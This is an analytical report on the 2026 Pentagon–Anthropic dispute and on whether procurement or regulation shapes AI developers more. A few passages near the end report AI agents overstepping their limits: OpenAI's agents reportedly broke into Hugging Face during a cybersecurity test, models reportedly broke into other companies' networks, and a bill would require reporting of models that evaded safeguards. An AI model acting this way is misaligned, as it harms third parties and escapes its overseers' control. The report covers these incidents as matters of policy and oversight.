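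Anthropic's government contracts together bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may leave out what Palantir and other contractors paid to use Claude in their government products, but it is still very low for a company whose model was so important to classified work.

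Anthropic was much more worried about private sales. It told the California court that it might lose several billion dollars of 2026 revenue, but that projection covered Hegseth's boycott and the president's order as well as the exclusion. Judge Lin suspended the boycott and the order four weeks after officials announced them, so nobody can say how accurate the projection would have been.

There is little reporting on customers or investors who actually left. Four trade associations told the appeals court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", but named no companies and gave no amounts (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. Anthropic could easily do without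 the money, as it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

Anthropic had to describe the damage again in the fall, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its draft prospectus, it warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the president's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the version that became public on October 26, Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contract protections, and that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the lawsuits end, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company amended the prospectus on November 2 to add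 its third-quarter results.

These are warnings about what might happen, and companies put many of them in a prospectus because investors can sue over an omitted risk. But investors can also sue if a company describes a loss it has already suffered as only a possibility. The word "may", seven months after the designation, therefore suggests that Anthropic had not yet suffered a loss big enough to matter to investors.

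The prospectus also mentions a separate government measure that makes any harm to Anthropic harder to trace to the Pentagon's exclusion. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. Customers who became nervous about Anthropic over the summer could have been reacting to either measure, and the export restrictions probably disrupted more people's work.

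Overall sales show no sign of a large loss. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was close to what the company had expected in February for the whole year. Fortune reported in November that revenue had grown by about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the designation, and by about 47% in the third.

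The third-quarter slowdown has more likely causes than the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Mowshowitz points to complaints about Anthropic's recent models and strong competition from OpenAI. Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Sales might still have grown faster without the exclusion, but any effect was too small to show in the totals.

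| Loss | Status | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement | Realized, though the date is disputed | Just under $2 million committed; up to $198 million more was possible | Contract records; court filings |
| An investment by 1789 Capital | Reported | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Press reports |
| Contracts and partnerships with other businesses | Claimed | No figures | TechNet |
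| Revenue in 2026 | Projected | Several billion dollars | Anthropic, in court |
| Later sales and reputation | Warned of | No figures | Business Standard; Nolan |

### Support from the public and rivals' staff

The dispute also won Anthropic some customers. Claude rose to number two in the app store, so many people were downloading it at the time, but the ranking does not measure how many paid for it or kept using it. Most of Anthropic's growth since then may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

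Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. OpenAI's staff also joined the public criticism of their company's deal. Within days, OpenAI announced its March amendment on purchased data. If the Pentagon signed the amendment, it was one of the few concessions the department made because of public opinion. The staff protests did not stop either company from taking the work.

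### Removing Claude during a war

On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days. In her memorandum, she told officials to add the restriction to all current and future contracts and to notify contractors within 30 days. Only Davies could grant a temporary exemption, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and an office requesting one had to show it had no workable alternative.

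The war on Iran began within a day of Hegseth's announcement, about a week before the Pentagon formally designated Claude a security risk. US forces were reportedly relying on Claude in combat operations at the time. The D.C. Circuit did not want to force the military to keep dealing with Anthropic during a war, but the military was already doing so by choice because it had no replacement ready.

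Anthropic's two restrictions do not seem to have hindered the military's use of Claude. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that even if the military had used Claude in the strike on the Iranian school, this would not have crossed either red line. Anthropic also kept supplying the model, as it had offered to do in February, so the Pentagon never found out how suddenly losing Claude would have affected it.

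The department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) quotes Hegseth boasting at the time that the Pentagon had kicked the company "out of our building—forever", although by the department's count up to a third of its AI workflows still depended on Anthropic.

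The 180 days ended on September 2. Eight days later, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had been moved and promised to move the rest by the end of the month. His figure is not directly comparable with the one from June, which covered AI workflows in general. Both figures came from officials who wanted the removal to look quick.

The Pentagon finished the removal by early October. It had aimed for the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. 정 gives the delay as about two months, though from the dates it appears closer to one. That is a fairly short delay for a large military software project in wartime. The Pentagon does not appear to have published what the switch cost.

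### The Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic

Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April, Axios reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, then Anthropic's latest model. Two days later, CNBC reported that President Trump thought a deal for Pentagon use was "possible". TechNet and the other trade groups cited both stories to argue that officials did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous.

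Judge Lin reached a similar conclusion in August. She found that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, and wrote that this was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Lin was deciding whether the government's stated reason was honest, but the same facts also weakened the exclusion as leverage over Anthropic, because a company has less reason to give in when it sees that its customer is still trying to buy.

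Administration officials still disagreed about how to treat Anthropic after Lin's ruling. In early September, the Pentagon had to reaffirm the exclusion after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and the defense industry (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was right about the designation under section 4713, which Lin had no power to review.

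### Were the replacements as good?

Michael told reporters in September that the switch had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both", Vincent reports.

There are good reasons to discount this. Michael was judging his own decision, and he had held stock in xAI, which makes Grok. The comparison may also have been unfair, because Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier and its users were probably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude. Grok's speed is not evidence that its answers are correct. The Pentagon has not published tests that would settle the matter.

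Other officials were less enthusiastic about the military's AI tools, but their complaints do not show that Claude was better either. The official who worked much faster with Claude at home was comparing it with GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal that had never offered Claude. That official mainly complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and that other software could not use its models. Adding Claude to the portal would not have fixed either problem. Another official, however, liked the tools and refused to look at any staff work that had not been through an AI model at least once.

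The replacements seem to have been good enough for the military to continue its work. Use of OpenAI's tools was reportedly rising by October. It is unknown whether analysts did better or worse work during the months of switching. A decline in their work would be the most important harm to the Pentagon.

### What contractors had to check

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a program for tracking spare parts. The program does not contain Claude, but the company's engineers used Claude to write some of the code and test it for security flaws. Under federal contract rules, a section 4713 exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, so the company has to look at how it built the program as well as what it delivers.

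A contractor must first find everywhere its Pentagon work involves Claude, then replace Claude and certify in writing, contract by contract, that it has done so. To bid on new work, it must either redesign the product without Claude or ask for a waiver, which Davies's memorandum made very hard to get.

Code is the most awkward part to deal with because engineers seldom label the lines an AI model wrote, so a company may be unable to identify or remove them later. According to TechNet, contractors had no clear guidance on what to do about work that Claude had already helped produce.

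The trade groups also complained about the timetable. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days, but the groups' members reported that contracting officers wanted them to start complying within days or weeks. Some members said they would need at least six months of development and training to replace Claude and make their products as secure as they had been. Many had found no workable substitute for some tasks.

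The groups represent companies that sell or use Claude, and their brief gives no names or costs, so it is poor evidence of how much the industry spent. It is better evidence of what contractors had to do, because most of those steps come from the memorandum and the standard contract clauses. The groups probably overstated one problem when they wrote that a cloud company could not tell whether it might still offer Claude to customers with no military connection. By then Lin had suspended the boycott and the government's lawyers had disavowed it, although an appeal was pending.

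These costs fell on companies that had no part in the argument over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon will probably bear some of them through higher prices or later deliveries.

### Did suppliers become more cautious?

In their brief, TechNet and its allies predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. The largest suppliers evidently still thought the business was worth having, since the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks nine days after the filing.

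That is only partial evidence against the prediction. The eight were mostly very large companies with their own lawyers and lobbyists, and several had worked for the military for years. A startup that decides not to bid on a Pentagon contract leaves no public record. Companies that signed the May agreements also did not yet know that a court would allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier over its terms, because that ruling came in September.

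The evidence of caution about Anthropic is better, and includes the lawyers' advice in Law360 to consider dropping its products entirely. But Anthropic's sales suggest that few large customers followed such advice outside their Pentagon work. The advice makes most sense for a contractor with a small commercial business and many Pentagon contracts.

Contractors also have a new reason to build products that can switch between models, because companies that had to remove Claude in 2026 learned how expensive it is to depend on one. Such products would benefit the Pentagon by making the next exclusion cheaper. They would also make it easier for contractors to return to Claude if the courts or a later administration lifted the ban.

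### How much each side needed the other

In February 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude much more than Anthropic depended on Pentagon contracts. The military had no other frontier model in place for its classified work and took about seven months to find replacements. Anthropic could have lost all its government business with little effect on its revenue. It was vulnerable only through its private customers, many of which also sell to the government. Hegseth's boycott would have hurt Anthropic through those customers, but the government could not defend that part of the exclusion in court.

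Other suppliers have more to lose than Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that good relations with US government agencies are critical to its business. The threat that failed against Anthropic would probably have worked much better against xAI, which objected least to the Pentagon's terms.

By October neither side depended on the other. The Pentagon had at least three suppliers of frontier models and could replace any of them faster than it had replaced Claude. This strengthened its position with OpenAI, Google and xAI, because each now knew the military could manage without it. The Pentagon had little left to threaten Anthropic with. It could still offer to let the company back in, but a contract worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue was an even weaker inducement than in 2025.

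The exclusion will continue to put the Pentagon at a disadvantage whenever Anthropic has the best model for a job. Michael said the Pentagon should buy from several developers because the leader changes every month, perhaps every week. That is also a reason not to bar one of the leading developers permanently. For example, if the next Claude is better than its rivals at finding weaknesses in enemy networks, the military will have to do without it or make an exception to its ban.

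## Whether contracting moves developers more than regulation does

Excluding Anthropic was the harshest measure the Pentagon took as a customer, but it did not get the company to change its terms. Other parts of the government had more success with developers in 2026. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June, the company switched them off for everyone. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and OpenAI did. By December the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly persuaded three developers to pause part of their research. None of these agencies is known to have used a contract as leverage. National-security officials have gained a good deal of influence over developers, much of it outside procurement.

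### The episodes compared

| Who asked | Instrument | For what | What the developer did | Would it have done so anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, of OpenAI | Access to GenAI.mil | "All lawful uses" | Accepted after months of hesitation | Probably not |
| The Pentagon, of Anthropic | Threats, then exclusion | An end to its last two usage restrictions | Refused | Does not apply |
| The Commerce Department, of Anthropic | Export restrictions | Limits on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Switched both off for all customers | Almost certainly not |
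| White House offices, of OpenAI | Informal request | A limited release of GPT-5.6 | Limited the release | Possibly |
| The NSA, of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Informal request | A pause in cryptography research | Reportedly paused | Probably not |
| The federal AI testing center, of five companies | Voluntary agreements | Models to test | Agreed | Probably, at least in part |
| California, of all large developers | Statute (SB 53) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Most already had frameworks | Mostly |
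| New York, of all large developers | Statute (RAISE Act) | Similar duties | Not yet bound | Too early to tell |
| California, of OpenAI | Lawsuit | Liability for a break-in by its agents | Case pending | Too early to tell |

The last column is a judgment based on the public evidence. Contracting worked best where the Pentagon wanted permission to use a model in a certain way. The requests and orders about model releases and research came from officials who were not acting as buyers.

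### Model releases in June 2026

Anthropic limited access to its strongest model, Mythos Preview, before any official is known to have asked it to. In April it kept the model from the public because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Selected partners, including government security specialists, could use it.

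The specialists' results alarmed officials. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, which relays reporting from The Economist, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, and the company reportedly refused. The Commerce Department then imposed its restrictions. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, asked the administration to lift what they called a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend networks.

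Anthropic's responses to the Pentagon and the Commerce Department make a useful comparison because both came in the same year. The Pentagon threatened the company's business and got no concession, while the Commerce Department used a legal power and got more than it had demanded. But the Commerce Department's demand was easier to accept. Anthropic could obey an export rule for a few weeks without giving up anything it believed in, whereas the Pentagon wanted it to abandon restrictions it considered part of its purpose.

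Within weeks, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. According to The Information, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would comply and that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

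Neither office buys AI for the military. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products to an export restriction, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. It may have been willing to limit the release anyway. In September it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and at first it planned to give the strongest capabilities only to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

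### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. It is part of the Pentagon, so its requests could look like more demands from a defense customer.

In July, Anthropic was still publishing its cryptography research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

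*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause.

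On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

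The statement neither announced a pause nor denied that one had happened. It defended the research as good practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies and the administration coordinated their public statements that day, so both sides may have preferred not to mention a pause.

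Two days later, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei had written the day before that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The pause probably happened, although the evidence comes from anonymous sources and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not comment.

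The developers would probably have kept the most dangerous findings secret without being asked, but given how they defended the research in public, they probably would not have stopped looking for more. The pause is therefore good evidence that the NSA changed the developers' behavior.

It is much weaker evidence of a customer's leverage. Anthropic had less defense business to lose than its two rivals because the Pentagon had excluded it in March, yet it seems to have paused before Google did. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the NSA as a user of Mythos. The agency still had the model in April, according to Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). But government work was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, and nobody has reported that the NSA offered or threatened any contract.

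Altman said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. OpenAI had taken months to accept the Pentagon's terms for GenAI.mil, where the issue was what a customer could do with a product.

The NSA's legal authority is also unclear. The agency has sent developers proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and perhaps give the NSA a first look at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptography. Staff on secret government projects often need clearances, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Doing so here would be its strictest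 limit on cryptography since its failed attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s, according to Geo News.

The NSA's influence probably came from its expertise, its access to secrets the developers could not see, and the memory of what had happened to Anthropic in June. Commercial motives may have helped. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. But the NSA would probably have got much the same response from developers if it had never bought a model.

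One of the sources told Reuters that complying with the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers risk losing access to their own work if the government classifies it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues that the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same mathematics.

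### What regulators can require

State laws have so far been less demanding than these informal requests. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

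Most leading developers had already published such frameworks when California passed the law, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. The law mainly makes it harder for these developers to drop the practice quietly. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of that size would matter mostly for the publicity.

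New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws have survived attempts in Congress to override state AI rules. Republicans wanted to do this through the fiscal 2026 defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text, Fox News reported. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to look for state laws it could challenge in court.

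California's lawsuit may matter more than either statute. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If California wins, OpenAI may have to change how it contains its models during testing, which its known Pentagon contracts do not cover. The case is at an early stage, so it is not yet clear what state regulators can achieve.

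The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined since. The companies supply versions with few or no guardrails so that testers can see what the models can do without restrictions. CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release.

Security agencies seem to be taking over part of this work. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter supporting CAISI called its staff a trusted resource for developers. It also cited a June Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in CAISI as national-security concerns grew. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret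 regulatory regime.

VandeHei does not name the models or explain the legal basis, so the claim is hard to check. If the claim is right, the most powerful federal control over new models is one that Congress never voted on and that developers cannot easily challenge. That control would still be regulation rather than purchasing, because it would affect products the government has no plans to buy.

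### Anthropic's change to its safety policy

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped this commitment and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

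The timing led some people to suspect that the Pentagon was behind the change. Anthropic attributed it to competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals were racing ahead. CNN quoted a person familiar with the matter saying that the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks.

No evidence beyond the timing has emerged to link Anthropic's policy change to Hegseth's demands. Those demands were about what the military could do with Claude, and neither his ultimatum nor the published emails are known to mention a pause in training. Anthropic is also unlikely to have rewritten such a long policy in response to a meeting held the same day. It publicly refused the demands two days later, which would be odd if it had meant the change as a concession. A military buyer might prefer a supplier that has not promised to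 stop work, but no official is known to have raised this with Anthropic.

Regulation did not prevent the change either. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Which decisions contracts have reached

Contracts have changed the rules on military use of AI more than anything else has, because the usage policies of OpenAI, Google and xAI no longer determine what the Pentagon may do with their models.

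Military buyers have also influenced how models behave, though mainly in versions made for the government, such as Claude Gov. There is no sign that their influence changed the chatbots the public uses.

Contracts have had much less effect on training. The Pentagon can pay for a special version of a model, but no published agreement specifies when a developer must train its next general model, how large to make it or when to stop. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models speeds up delivery to the Pentagon, but developers still decide when, or whether, to release them to everyone else.

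Safety testing is a partial exception. The risk forecasts and joint exercises in the 2025 agreements give officials information, but the released documents do not show that a developer must pass a test before it trains or sells a model. In remarks reproduced by the AI Now Institute, its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, questioned whether developers whose models had recently broken into other companies' networks were fit to help design safeguards. She called letting them judge life-or-death risks a "subversion of democratic processes."

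### Bills in Congress

In the fall of 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would use contracts to expand the Pentagon's oversight. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress passes wider AI regulation.

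The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the department who has access to their training and to their model weights (the files that contain a trained model). They would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted, and certify every 90 days that all this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model.

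These duties are stricter than SB 53's in several respects, and they would apply to the developer's security in general, not only to the military's use of its product. But the bill's coverage depends on how officials count contract value toward the $100 million threshold. The 2025 contracts pass if officials count the $200 million ceiling, but fall far short if they count only the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon first committed. The bill might also miss Anthropic, because the Pentagon considers it a security risk and no longer buys from it.

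The annual defense authorization bill would regulate the Pentagon itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer waive them unilaterally. It would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it off, and that the military keep records of how the system chose its targets. It would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

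Senator Mark Kelly supplied part of the text. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision on human authority over lethal force. Most of the text came from a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The draft would give Anthropic only part of what it wanted. A drone that finds enemy vehicles and fires without human approval could still be legal if an operator could monitor it and stop it in time. The committee even urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The draft's surveillance text is less specific than that of the rival Democratic bills, so the gap for purchased data on Americans may remain. Enforcement is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check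 autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

None of this was law by mid-October. The House passed a $1.15 trillion version in July, mostly along party lines, while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate text was still the committee's version on October 15, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. The House has different priorities for AI. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models faster.

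Congress also knows little about the contracts it might want to change. In her July letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had held talks that failed with any company other than Anthropic and the eight that signed. The answer would help show how well contracting works as leverage, because a developer that quietly refused the Pentagon's terms would not appear in the public evidence.

### Governing by procurement

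Well before the Anthropic dispute, legal scholars disagreed about using contracts to govern AI. Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, argue that agencies should write responsible-use terms into their AI contracts. An agency can do this immediately, without new legislation, and can fit the terms to a particular use. Coglianese and Lampmann also hope suppliers will carry the better practices over to their private customers.

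Events since 2025 support the scholars' claim that contracting works faster than legislation. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's terms with one memorandum, while Congress was still debating autonomous weapons ten months later. There is less support for their hope that government terms would carry over to private customers, since developers have mostly kept the military's terms and the public's separate. The scholars also had in mind agencies that want more accountability from suppliers, but contracting works just as quickly for an agency that wants fewer limits.

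Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger's *Procurement as Policy* (2019) warns that when an agency buys a machine-learning system, it adopts policies that engineers have built into the design, often without the expert deliberation and public participation that a formal rule would require. One example is how often a military model should refuse an order. The Pentagon and OpenAI discussed this in private, and the public learned of the discussions only through a lawsuit over government records. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policy decisions, not to stop buying such systems.

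Albert Sanchez-Graells (2024) is more pessimistic in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that public buyers lack the expertise and independence to act as regulators and end up leaving important decisions to the companies they are supposed to control. He would give the job to an independent authority. Tillipman similarly objects to setting military AI policy by contract, on the grounds that a negotiated agreement lacks the public debate and durability of a law and that its limits depend on whether the supplier can enforce them.

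The GSA's consultation on its clause for civilian agencies partly answers these critics by showing that officials can allow public deliberation in procurement, although the Pentagon did not do so for the "any lawful use" term.

Contracts are a reasonable way to govern matters on which the buyer and the public want the same thing, but a poor way to protect people whose interests conflict with the buyer's. The buyer and the public both want to know quickly if someone steals a model's weights, so the Banks–Gillibrand bill is a sensible use of purchasing power even if wider regulation follows. But an American whose location data the Pentagon has bought is not a party to its agreement with OpenAI, cannot read most of it and probably cannot enforce it. A law would protect that person far better, even if it were slow to arrive.

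### Defense ministries in other countries

No other democracy's defense ministry seems to have comparable power over the leading developers. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar a supplier from public contracts on national-security grounds, which resembles the American power to exclude. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would lose little if the British military stopped buying from them, and Britain cannot restrict their exports from the United States. France has more leverage over Mistral, a French developer that has a framework agreement with the country's armed forces ministry, because Mistral is much smaller and sells itself partly on being European. However, Mistral's models trail the American leaders', so France's influence over it matters less to frontier development.
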